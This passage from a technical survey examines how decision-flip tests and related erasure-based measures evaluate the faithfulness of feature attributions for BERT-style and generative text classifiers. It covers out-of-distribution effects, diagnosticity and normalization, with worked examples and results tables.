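The opposite failure also occurs, where a reasonable ranking produces no flip. In the film-review fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words", integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing those three with the unknown-word symbol lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%. Replacing more words raised it again, to 94.8% with only "words" left. When Crothers and colleagues deleted the same three words instead, the probability fell only to 88.0%. Removing the same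 evidence therefore had a different effect depending on whether the words were replaced or deleted, and a classifier that started out less confident might have flipped under one method and not the other.

They also represented each masked text by the average of its vectors in the encoder's second-to-last layer, and compared this with the average for unmasked texts. The more tokens they masked, the further the representations moved from the unmasked average and the more alike they became, presumably because the same symbol filled more of each text. In SST-2, where the sampled texts averaged 12 tokens, masking two tokens moved the representations far from those of unmasked texts. In the Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens, masking two had little effect, but a flip usually required masking many more. RoBERTa's representations of these comments moved less than BERT's, which may be why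 so few of its decisions flipped.

This is good evidence that the masked inputs are unusual to the classifier, but weaker evidence that their strangeness causes the flips. A positive review that loses its positive words should move away from other positive reviews even if the classifier handles the gaps perfectly. Masking the same number of unimportant words would help separate the effect of lost evidence from that of unnatural text.

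A flip may not make sense to a reader even when the text is natural. One news item began "Venezuela prepares for Chavez recall vote", and BERT labeled it world news. Replacing "vote" with "election" changed the label to business news, and so did masking "vote". The replacement keeps the meaning and reads normally, so the first flip can't be explained by unnatural text or by the loss of anything a reader would consider evidence. The classifier depended on the word "vote" itself, and an attribution that ranked it first would be right about the model.

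Crothers and colleagues propose calling the score "sensitivity to iterative masking" rather than faithfulness. They still accept using it to compare explanations of the same model, but not to compare different models.

### Why strange inputs undermine an explanation

A defender of erasure could reply that if the label changed after someone masked a word, the masking alone changed it. Hase and colleagues accept this, and they consider the usual objection, that nobody can tell the effect of lost information from the effect of strange input, too weak when applied to a single trained model. Asking what the model would have predicted if masked text had been familiar is asking about a different model with different training.

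Hase and colleagues' own objection concerns what people take an explanation to mean. A person who reads that "wonderful" was important expects to learn how the model came to treat the word as evidence, which should depend on the training data. On inputs unlike the training data, the model's output also depends on the random starting weights and on settings the developer chose for other reasons. Hase and colleagues call an explanation based on such outputs "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

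They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask symbol, which never occurred in the training data. Every importance score therefore depends on the model's output probability for that unfamiliar input.

Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random weights, both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the lone mask symbol 0.30 and the second gives it 0.80. Masking "wonderful" lowers the probability by 0.65 in the first copy, which flips the decision, and by 0.15 in the second, which does not flip the decision. The single-token flip rate for positive words is 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about every word in the dictionary.

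The argument is strongest when erasure removes most of the input, as it does here. Deleting one word from a long review leaves plenty of text that the model has learned to interpret. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting a single token lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on pairs of sentences and 1.1 on long reading-comprehension passages. Deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does to compute its scores, lowered it by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points. These drops include the effect of lost evidence as well as any effect of unnatural text, so the unnaturalness of a single deletion can't have lowered accuracy much overall. The argument therefore casts less doubt on the single-token flip rate than on a fraction to flip of 0.50.

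### How often erased text falls outside the normal range

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often erasure produces abnormal text for Gemma-2b, a small model that generates text one token at a time. They tested a version fine-tuned separately on each classification dataset and the publicly released instruction-tuned version, which was trained to follow written requests but not specifically for these tasks.

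Their test uses negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words of a text. They calculated it for the original texts and set a limit at the 99th percentile, which about 1% of the originals exceeded. They counted an altered text as outside the normal range if its value exceeded that limit. For 200 texts per dataset, they altered the top-ranked 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results.

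The table gives the percentage of altered AG News articles that fell outside the range for the instruction-tuned model. The fluent edits came from Pythia-1.4B, another language model, which had been trained to fill gaps in a text.

| Method of erasure | Ranked by gradient length | Ranked by gradient times input | Ranked by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 11.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
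| Unknown-word symbol | 98.0 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Mask symbol | 86.4 | 94.1 | 98.2 |
| Zeroed attention | 78.9 | 58.7 | 50.8 |
| Fluent edits | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Deletion produced abnormal text for more than half of the inputs under two of the rankings but for only 11.6% under the third. On SST-2 the contrast was larger, at 83.8% for gradient times input and 21.9% for gradient length. The attribution method determines which words are deleted, and some deletions damage the text more than others. A flip test that compares two attributions by deletion may therefore compare them on inputs of very different quality. A random control has the same weakness, since deleting random words may leave the text more or less natural than deleting the top-ranked ones.

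The mask symbol did badly here, although Hase and colleagues found it one of the two safest choices. This is probably because BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text with masked words, while Gemma was pretrained to predict the next word from intact text.

The fine-tuned model showed little of the problem. No combination of erasure method and attribution put more than 8.8% of the texts outside the model's range on AG News, or more than 3.4% on SST-2. Damage that doesn't matter to the task may have little effect on a model trained only for that task. Alternatively, the test may have stopped working on this model. It relies on the model's own predictions of which words are likely, and earlier research cited by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language needed to detect unusual text.

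A second result favors lost evidence as the explanation for the fine-tuned model's flips. For each text, the researchers ranked the attribution methods by how many tokens had to change before the label flipped, then compared the rankings across different ways of erasing tokens. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings largely agreed. For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings from the three editing models agreed with one another, but those from deletion, the two symbols and zeroed attention agreed poorly with them. If strange text were seriously distorting the fine-tuned model's flips, the different kinds of strangeness would probably have produced more disagreement there too.

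### What fluent replacement puts back

Fluent edits keep the text natural, but the new word always brings its own meaning. Suppose the erased word in the running example is "is", which expresses no opinion. If an editor replaces it with "isn't", the sentence becomes "The plot drags but the acting isn't wonderful", and a flip to "negative" would be reasonable. That flip would show the effect of adding "isn't" without showing that "is" mattered to the original decision.

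In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test, an editor model receives the text with gaps and the label that came second in the original prediction, and fills the gaps with words meant to produce that label. If the decision doesn't flip, the test opens more gaps, up to half of the text. On IMDB reviews, filling even randomly placed gaps flipped 30.0% of the instruction-tuned model's decisions when the editor was Pythia-1.4B, and 55.5% when it was GPT-J, a model about four times as large. Both percentages include the effect of whatever evidence the gaps removed, but the difference between them depends on what the editors wrote. A flip rate from this test is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rates of other rankings tested with the same editor.

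They also acknowledge that an editor may have learned the same shortcuts as the classifier. It could then flip the decision with a word that has no real connection to the label. Editing long texts also takes a lot of computation.

The opposite problem arises when the replacement model tries to restore the original. *Double Trouble* examined input marginalization, a method by Kim and colleagues that scores a word by replacing it with BERT's suggestions. Write $x_i$ for the original word, $f(x)$ for the classifier's probability on the full text, and $f(x_{i \to w})$ for its probability with the word $w$ in that place. If BERT gives $w$ the probability $p(w)$, the average change in the prediction is

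$$f(x) - \sum_w p(w)\, f(x_{i \to w}) = \sum_{w \neq x_i} p(w)\,\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{i \to w})\bigr)$$

The original word drops out of the sum on the right because putting it back leaves the text unchanged. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the whole expression can't exceed $1 - p(x_i)$. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the average change from replacing it is at most 0.0003, even if the classifier depends on that word completely. Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer three times, and the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero every time.

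BERT's first guess for a missing word was the original word about 49% of the time in film reviews, 60% in pairs of sentences and 65% in reading-comprehension passages. A single-token flip test that replaced each word with this guess would therefore often run the classifier on unchanged text and record no flip. Erasing several neighboring words at once reduces the problem, because BERT then has less context for guessing them.

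Pham and colleagues also found that the result of a test depends on whether the attribution and the test erase words in the same way. They scored input marginalization and leave-one-out by how fast the classifier's confidence fell as they removed the top-ranked words, with lower scores being better. On SST-2, leave-one-out scored better when the test deleted words (0.424 against 0.473), and input marginalization scored better when the test replaced them with BERT's guesses (0.492 against 0.507). Leave-one-out therefore has the same advantage in deletion-based flip tests that LIME has on comprehensiveness.

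*Noiser* (2025) adds a small, bounded amount of noise to the tokens' embeddings instead of replacing words, and measures how much noise can be added without changing the prediction. This keeps the input close to the original. But the noise has to leave the prediction unchanged, so the method can compute attributions but can't replace the erasure step in a flip test.

### Training the model on erased text

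If erased text is a problem because the model wasn't trained on such text, one remedy is to train on it. The oldest version of this is remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. It erases the top-ranked words from the training and test texts, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Pham and colleagues did this on SST-2, ranking words by leave-one-out scores. Deleting the top 10% of words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6%, while deleting a random 10% lowered it only to 89.2%. The new classifiers were trained on texts with missing words, so a lack of such texts in training can't explain the gap.

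But the new classifier isn't the one that needed explaining. Suppose positive reviews usually contain both "wonderful" and "superb", and the original classifier used only "wonderful". An attribution that ranks "wonderful" first is faithful, but once that word is erased, the new classifier can learn to use "superb", and accuracy hardly changes. An earlier study by Madsen and others reduced this problem by recalculating the ranking after each round of erasure and erasing again. Madsen and colleagues also note that repeated training takes a lot of computation, and that erasure guided by the correct labels can leak those labels to the new classifier, for instance through the pattern of gaps.

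Hase and colleagues instead train the classifier once, on intact and erased texts together, then use and explain that same classifier. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. The classifier learns which labels tend to go with the remaining words, so its response to missing tokens reflects the data. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on erased text rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the methods of erasure almost disappeared.

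The training also lowered many of the explanation scores. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points for LIME and from 55.8 to 31.6 for the best set of tokens found by random search. LIME thus went from slightly behind random search to slightly ahead, though the margins of error overlap. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get on a standard model because its confidence on strange inputs readily jumps to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring the standard model on the grounds that it seems easier to explain.

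This remedy would probably also leave fewer inputs that flip tests can use. A classifier trained on heavily erased texts should learn to give an almost empty text the most common label. On a dataset like the Wikipedia comments, that label is "harmless". The spurious flips to "toxic" would disappear, but many harmless comments would never flip, so the fraction to flip could not separate good rankings from bad ones on those comments.

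Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to any amount of erasure. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts were intact and the other half had a random share of their tokens masked, from 0% to 100%. They then checked whether texts masked according to an attribution were still normal inputs for the model. To do this, they recorded the range of the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts and calculated how improbable a test text's values would be within that range. This check can detect an abnormal input but can't prove that an input is normal.

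Their faithfulness test then masks the top-ranked tokens in steps, recalculates the attribution after each step, and compares the model's performance with its performance under random masking. They applied it to nine attribution methods on 16 datasets. Methods that compute their scores by masking became consistently more faithful with this training, which makes sense because their calculations no longer depended on unfamiliar inputs. But the test also masks tokens, so these methods have the same advantage that Pham and colleagues found for leave-one-out under deletion.

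*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, scores are faithful only if they predict the effect of altering the input and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. A perfect flip score from deleting words would therefore not establish faithfulness for an ordinary classifier. The definition is strict, but it follows from Hase and colleagues' argument.

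Anyone who trains a classifier from the start can adopt these methods with a modest loss of accuracy. They don't help an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use, because training it further would change it.

### Testing the same model in two ways

An auditor can also repeat the test with a different method of erasure, without changing the model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters in *ICE*. They kept the top-ranked 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any replacements that indicate a label. They measured how much of the original prediction the kept tokens preserved, and how often they preserved more of it than random sets of the same size. This second measure, the win rate, is 50% for an attribution no better than chance.

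Switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The largest change was for a Llama 3.2 model judging how two sentences relate. Attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient's barely changed (83.7% and 83.4%). A researcher who used only one method would have ranked attention either slightly ahead of the gradient (deletion) or far behind it (replacement).

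Neither deletion nor replacement produces natural text. In the paper's example, keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" leaves "gorgeous seductive" after deletion and "gorgeous a seductive an" after replacement. The second is nearly as long as the original but no more grammatical than the first. The test also alters 80% of the text. A single-token flip test alters much less, so the two methods may disagree less there. On short texts, the median difference between them was only 1.7 points.

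Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and replacement and treating the difference as a measure of uncertainty. For a Qwen model on the same sentence-pair task, attention's win rate was 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement. Both methods could still be wrong in the same direction, but the agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of shortened text.

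## Whether flip scores can tell good attributions from random ones

An attribution that gives every word a random score contains no information about the classifier, so a useful measure of faithfulness should rate it below a real attribution. Chan and colleagues tested six measures this way. On average across two classifiers, comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and the two flip scores did worst.

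### Diagnosticity

Let $u$ and $v$ be two attributions for the same text. Write $u \succ v$ if $u$ is the more faithful of the two, and $u \succ_F v$ if the measure $F$ gives $u$ the better score. The diagnosticity of $F$ is the probability that it gets such a pair right:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Computing this requires pairs in which $u$ is certainly more faithful, but nobody has the true explanations needed to find them. Chan and colleagues instead used pairs in which $u$ is very likely more faithful. If that likelihood is above $1-\varepsilon$ for every pair, the result differs from the true diagnosticity by less than $\varepsilon$. This is because at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs are in the wrong order, which limits their effect on the result to $\varepsilon$, however the measure scores them.

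Each pair contained two attributions for a randomly chosen test text. One came from an attribution method picked at random from six, and the other gave each token a random number between 0 and 1. The six methods were LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of plain and integrated gradients. For each kind of gradient, one version used the average over the embedding's components, and the other used the length of the vector. The experiment used 8,000 pairs for each combination of a dataset (SST, IMDB or AG) and a classifier (BERT or a convolutional network, CNN).

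Two of the six measures are new here. The importance correlation measures whether tokens with higher scores leave lower probabilities when each token is deleted separately. Monotonicity is the correlation between each token's score and the probability just before its deletion, when tokens are deleted cumulatively from the top of the ranking down.

The table gives the average diagnosticity for each classifier, the range over all six combinations, and the average number of classifier runs per text.

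| Measure | BERT | CNN | Range | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token flip | 8.1% | 10.5% | 3.3–17.3% | 1 |
| Fraction to flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 57.6–72.0% | 39.4 |
| Importance correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 65.5–72.2% | 87.1 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 68.3–77.1% | 87.1 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 70.4–79.3% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 71.4–81.7% | 5 |

Chan and colleagues recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and need only five runs. They consider the single-token score unacceptable despite its speed. With BERT, the fraction to flip did slightly better than the importance correlation but scored about nine points below comprehensiveness.

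Even the best measures get about one pair in four wrong, although one attribution in each pair is random. Two such measures will often disagree. For example, if each gets 70% of pairs right and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 42% of pairs.

In one of their examples, they ranked four attributions of the same CNN's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME was best and leave-one-out was worst by the fraction to flip, but sufficiency reversed the two. Integrated gradients came second and plain gradients third on both measures.

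### How ties arise

A flip score doesn't measure how much a probability changes. Deleting a word that lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't count as a flip, but deleting one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 does.

Suppose a classifier gives its label for a review a probability of 0.99. Deleting the top word of a real attribution lowers this to 0.51, and deleting the top word of a random attribution lowers it to 0.98. The first deletion has 48 times the effect of the second, but neither flips the decision, so both attributions get a single-token score of 0. Diagnosticity counts only the pairs in which the real attribution gets the better score, so a tie lowers it as much as a mistake does. This is why the single-token score has a diagnosticity of only 8%, when a coin toss would get 50%. Its diagnosticity can't be higher than the share of texts that the real attributions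 flip, and Chan and colleagues point out that this share was at most 14% in earlier work.

We know the correct ranking of the words in "a great cast and a moving story" for the linear classifier, so we can use it to calculate diagnosticity. "Great" contributes 1.2, "moving" 0.9, "cast" 0.2, "story" 0.1 and the other three words nothing. The table gives the chance that the correct ranking scores better than a random one, for three values of the bias. In the last column, a ranking's score is the fall in probability when we remove its top word.

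| Bias | Single-token flip | Fraction to flip | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 71% | 71% | 86% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| +0.5 | 0% | 0% | 86% |

Every failure in this table is a tie. In the first row, deleting either adjective flips the decision, so a random ranking ties with the correct one whenever it starts with an adjective, which happens two times in seven. In the second row, a flip requires deleting both adjectives, so the single-token score always ties. The fraction to flip ties only when the random ranking starts with both adjectives, which happens once in 21 times. In the last row, nothing ever flips, so the flip scores always tie, while the fall in probability ties only when the random ranking also starts with "great".

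The fraction to flip has both the highest figure in the table and the joint lowest. It compares rankings well when the decision flips after a few deletions, but can't compare them when the decision never flips. Chan and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs were ties. If one pair in eight was a tie, the fraction to flip got 77% of the remaining BERT pairs right, about the same as comprehensiveness.

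Ties also matter less when scores are averaged over a test set. Suppose that deleting the top token flips 10% of decisions for a real attribution and 3% for a random one, independently. The real attribution wins 9.7% of pairs, the random one wins 2.7%, and the other 87.6% are ties, so diagnosticity is only 9.7%. But over the 1,821 test sentences of SST, the two flip rates would differ by 7 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.8, so there would be little doubt about which attribution is random.

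Chan and colleagues say a measure can be used to compare attribution methods by their average scores or to spot individual explanations that are unfaithful. Diagnosticity is about individual explanations, so a low value is a good reason not to judge a single explanation by whether its top word flips the decision, but a weaker reason not to compare flip rates over thousands of texts.

### Decisions, probabilities and the limits the model sets

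One argument for flip scores is that people are affected by a classifier's decisions and rarely see its probabilities. If a website removes every comment that a classifier labels toxic, it removes a comment with a toxicity probability of 0.51 just as it removes one at 0.99. The writer may want to know which words to delete so that the comment stays up, and a deletion that only lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.51 would still leave the comment labeled toxic.

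This is a good reason to care about flips, but the scores are still tied. When no single word can change the decision, a single-token score of 0 is useful information about the comment, but we can't use it to judge the attribution because the best possible ranking would also score 0.

A second defense is that the model distorts probability measures as well. Besides the linear models described earlier, Edin and colleagues built two that combine four yes-or-no features in pairs. One outputs 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, plus 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is present. The other adds the same amounts only if both features of a pair are present. With all four features present, both models output 1.0. The highest possible comprehensiveness, averaged over all depths of removal, is 0.60 for the "or" model and 0.925 for the "and" model, where removing one feature is enough to lose 0.7. The best possible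 ranking for the "or" model therefore scores lower than the worst possible ranking for the "and" model, which gets 0.65.

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to normalize each score by rescaling it to the range possible for that model and input. They tried this on twelve published models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, with eight attribution methods. They then computed the rank correlation between the orders before and after normalizing, where 1 means that the order stayed the same. Normalizing usually changed the order of the models more than the order of the attribution methods. For comprehensiveness on AG News, the correlation was 0.25 for the models and 0.90 for the methods. For sufficiency on SST-2, it was 0.43 and 0.92. One exception was sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where the order of the models stayed the same. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at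 leading venues that had compared models without normalizing, including Chrysostomou and Aletras's study of training with word salience.

These results don't weaken the case for using probability measures to tell a real attribution from a random one. Both attributions in a pair explain the same prediction, so they have the same lowest and highest possible scores, and normalizing can't reverse their order. Comprehensiveness would therefore have the same diagnosticity after normalization. The distortion affects comparisons between models and, to some extent, averages over texts.

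Flip scores have the same weakness, as the earlier example with two linear models showed. Edin and colleagues suspect that decision-flip measures unfairly favor models that rely on fewer features, but they didn't test this.

Normalization also takes time. Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of removal. Beam search is faster but still took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for 512 tokens on one high-end graphics processor. AG News needed a beam 200 times as wide as the other datasets, possibly because some of its words matter only in combination.

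### Erasing tokens in proportion to their scores

The measures so far use the ranking and mostly ignore the scores behind it. If two attributions pick the same ten words, comprehensiveness for those ten words is the same even if one attribution puts nearly all the weight on a single word. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, replace all-or-nothing removal with soft erasure. They multiply each component of a token's embedding $x_i$ by a random 0 or 1:

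$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

For comprehensiveness, $q_i$ is $1 - a_i$, where $a_i$ is the token's attribution on a scale from 0 to 1. A token that scores 0.9 loses about 90% of its components, and one that scores 0.1 loses about 10%. For sufficiency, $q_i$ is $a_i$, so high-scoring tokens keep most of their components. The final score for comprehensiveness is the fall in probability divided by the fall for an input of all zeros. For sufficiency it is one minus that ratio, so a higher score is better on both.

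They measured diagnosticity with five attribution methods: attention, attention times its gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The table compares soft erasure with ordinary "hard" erasure.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, hard | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, hard | Sufficiency, soft |
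|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 40.9% | 43.1% | 38.4% | 46.7% |
| Evidence Inference | 31.5% | 62.8% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| AG News | 41.6% | 64.9% | 38.5% | 29.4% |
| MultiRC | 43.4% | 40.6% | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Average | 39.4% | 52.9% | 34.9% | 46.2% |

Soft erasure did better in six of the eight comparisons. But half of the soft results and all of the hard ones are below 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 75% that Chan and colleagues found for the same two measures.

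The choice of attribution methods explains part of the difference. A third of Chan and colleagues' pairs used LIME or leave-one-out, which work by deleting words, and Zhao and Aletras used neither. This can't explain all of it, because even if comprehensiveness got every one of those pairs right with BERT, it must still have got about 65% of the gradient-based pairs right to reach its average. Another possible cause is that Zhao and Aletras count a rise in probability as no change, which can create ties at zero. They also noticed that real attributions often select the same word several times, while random ones spread over the text and sometimes remove more information. Whatever the cause, diagnosticity depends heavily on how the test is set up.

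Soft erasure is also biased toward attributions with high scores overall. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that such attributions keep more of the text in the sufficiency test, whether or not the high scores are on the right words. They examined a version for generative models that keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17 and integrated gradients 18. Random scores then got better soft sufficiency than six of the seven real attribution methods.

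Their remedy is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.40. The order stays the same, and any two attributions adjusted to the same target keep the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

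The adjustment fixed sufficiency, which then ranked random scores last with both models, averaged over five datasets. But comprehensiveness remained unreliable. On SST-2, it ranked random scores second out of nine attributions with one model and first with the other.

Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test on three classification datasets, removing tokens in steps of 5%, but they recorded the probability of a flip at each step instead of the change in the label's probability. Averaged over the datasets, random scores ranked last of nine with Llama and second to last with Mistral, another open model. So a test based only on labels separated random from real attributions better than a graded test did on the same models. Averaging over twenty steps and many texts probably recovers much of the information that a single flip loses.

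They expect value zeroing, which scores each token by zeroing its representation inside the model and measuring the effect, to set the upper limit when the test measures changes in probability. They don't necessarily expect this when the test measures flips, because a flip depends only on crossing the boundary between labels. With Mistral, attention did beat value zeroing on the flip test (0.302 against 0.283). But value zeroing isn't guaranteed to set the upper limit for probabilities either once several tokens are gone. It tests tokens one at a time, so it could rank both adjectives in "a wonderful, superb film" low.

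### Attributions that use the same operation as the test

Leave-one-out has an advantage in deletion tests because it also ranks words by deleting them. Zhou and Shah call an explanation $e^*$ a solution of a measure $m$ if no other explanation gets a higher score on the input:

$$m(x, e^*) \geq m(x, e) \quad \text{for all } e$$

The measures use only the text, the explanation and the model's predictions, so anyone who can run the model can search for a solution. With two labels, leave-one-out is already a solution of the single-token flip score, as noted earlier.

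The importance correlation is an even clearer case. It compares each token's attribution score with $p(x \setminus x_i)$, and the leave-one-out score is $p(x) - p(x \setminus x_i)$. Because $p(x)$ is constant within a text, the correlation is perfect for every model and every text in which the scores vary. Leave-one-out accounted for about a sixth of Chan and colleagues' pairs, and the importance correlation was almost certain to succeed on those. It needed only about 60% on the rest to average 66.9% with BERT.

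The advantage is less reliable when the test deletes several words. In the sentence about the cop story, leave-one-out had the worst fraction to flip of the four methods, even though it deletes words, as the test does. Leave-one-out measures each word's effect with all the others present, and the effect of deleting several words together may differ from the sum of those effects.

A direct search can find the best possible fraction to flip. For a 20-word sentence, deleting each word and then each pair of words takes 210 runs. If no single word flips the decision but some pair does, any ranking that starts with that pair gets 0.10, and no ranking can do better. The other 18 words can be in any order, so a ranking could put the third most important word last and still get the best possible score.

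Whether this is cheating depends on what the explanation is for. If the commenter whose post disappeared wants the shortest list of words to remove, the search gives that, and no further test is necessary. If a developer wants to know what the classifier relied on when it read the full text, a perfect score from the search is no evidence, because the search would have found the lowest fraction whatever the reason for the flip. The words it finds may be ones whose absence merely makes the classifier err. Zhou and Shah consider whether the measures themselves are at fault, but note that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are by far the most widely used, though wide use is only weak evidence that a measure works.

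A developer could also game the test by changing the model. Suppose a wrapper around a sentiment classifier leaves predictions on ordinary text unchanged but reverses the label whenever the first token is a mask symbol. An attribution that always ranks the first word highest then has a single-token flip rate of 100% when the test uses masks. A random ranking of a 20-word text would put the first word at the top only 5% of the time, so the attribution looks excellent even when compared with a random control. Yet the first word has no special role in the model's predictions on ordinary text. Testing with deletion as well as masking would expose this particular trick.

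### Tests with known answers

If we know in advance which part of a text supports a label, we can check an attribution without erasing anything. In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) build such texts, called mosaics, by joining sentences with different labels. A mosaic might contain two positive and two negative sentences in random order, with a separator token between them. Evidence for "positive" should be in the positive sentences, and evidence against it in the negative ones. They use only sentences that the classifier labels correctly when it sees them alone, so it has presumably found some evidence in each.

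The TextFocus score is the share of the attribution that has the right sign for its sentence. TextFocus sums the positive and negative scores separately within each sentence and divides both sums by the sentence's length. Suppose the explanation is for "positive" and the mosaic has two sentences. The positive sentence has four tokens, with scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The negative sentence has five, with scores of −0.5, −0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and 0. The amounts with the right sign are 0.9/4 = 0.225 and 0.9/5 = 0.18, and those with the wrong sign are 0.1/4 = 0.025 and 0.1/5 = 0.02. The TextFocus score is therefore 0.405/0.45 = 0.90. Scores placed without regard to the sentences would average about 0.5.

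Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with three datasets.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

In a check using a model with random weights, the average SST-2 score for integrated gradients fell to 0.51. The high scores therefore depend on what the classifier learned.

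The near-chance results are a problem for the estimates of diagnosticity. The plain gradient in this test was the average over the embedding's components, which is also one of Chan and colleagues' six methods. If this gradient is no better than random on their classifiers, a sixth of their pairs have no right answer, and even a perfect measure would score only about 92%. The problem is bigger for Zhao and Aletras. Two of their five methods, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, are in the bottom row, so a diagnosticity near 50% on those pairs might be correct.

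A mosaic can show that an attribution confuses evidence for a label with evidence against it, but not whether the attribution gives the most weight to the right word within a sentence. A method that put all its positive weight on "the" in the positive sentences and all its negative weight on "the" in the negative ones would score 1. The answers aren't fully certain either, since a positive review may contain some criticism. A classifier trained on single reviews may also behave unusually on four contradictory ones, although Mariotti and colleagues found that a sentence's position made little difference to how its tokens ranked.

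The mosaics used to score attributions could also test the flip measures. For a mosaic that the classifier labels positive, one ranking could start with the words from the positive sentences and another with the words from the negative sentences. A flip score should favor the first ranking. The expected answer would then come from how the text was put together, instead of from the assumption that any published method is better than random.

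Minimal pairs, two texts that differ in one known edit, give a more precise answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, made 100 of them by either deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence or adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to describe the internal state of GPT-2 Small, an early generative model, as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. Xie and Al-Moubayed then trained small classifiers to predict sentiment from these features. The attributions scored the features rather than tokens, and explained the classifiers' output rather than GPT-2's own predictions.

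They then checked whether the attributions gave higher scores to features that the edit had changed than to other features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.792 for features that appeared when they added sentiment, but only 0.520 for features that disappeared when they deleted it. This is probably because the methods explain the text they are given, and a feature that is no longer active contributes little to it.

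The edits also didn't always affect GPT-2 as expected. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared how strongly the model predicted "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word, before and after each edit. The difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. The word or clause that a person would call decisive is therefore not a reliable standard for judging attributions.

For token attributions, one could keep only the pairs in which deleting the word changes the predicted label. Whether the word was necessary to the decision or its absence disturbed the classifier, an attribution should not rank it near the bottom. But such pairs can't validate the single-token flip rate, because they also define importance by whether one deletion changes the label. The artificial tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted in training data avoid this problem, since training determines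 which token matters. One could count how often a flip score rates a ranking that starts with the planted token higher than a random one, though the result would apply only to models trained on planted tokens.

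## Flip tests on generative language models used as classifiers

A generative language model continues a text one token at a time and has no output reserved for "positive" or "negative". To classify a review, one prompts the model with the review and a question about its sentiment, and takes the model's answer as the decision. The flip test works as before. Unnatural text and the bias of soft erasure are still problems, and prompting also makes it harder to decide what counts as a changed answer and how many answers would have changed anyway.

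### Reading the decision

If the model's probabilities are available, one can compare the labels as candidates for the next token. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the word for label $y$ comes next after the prompt. Dividing by the total over all labels gives

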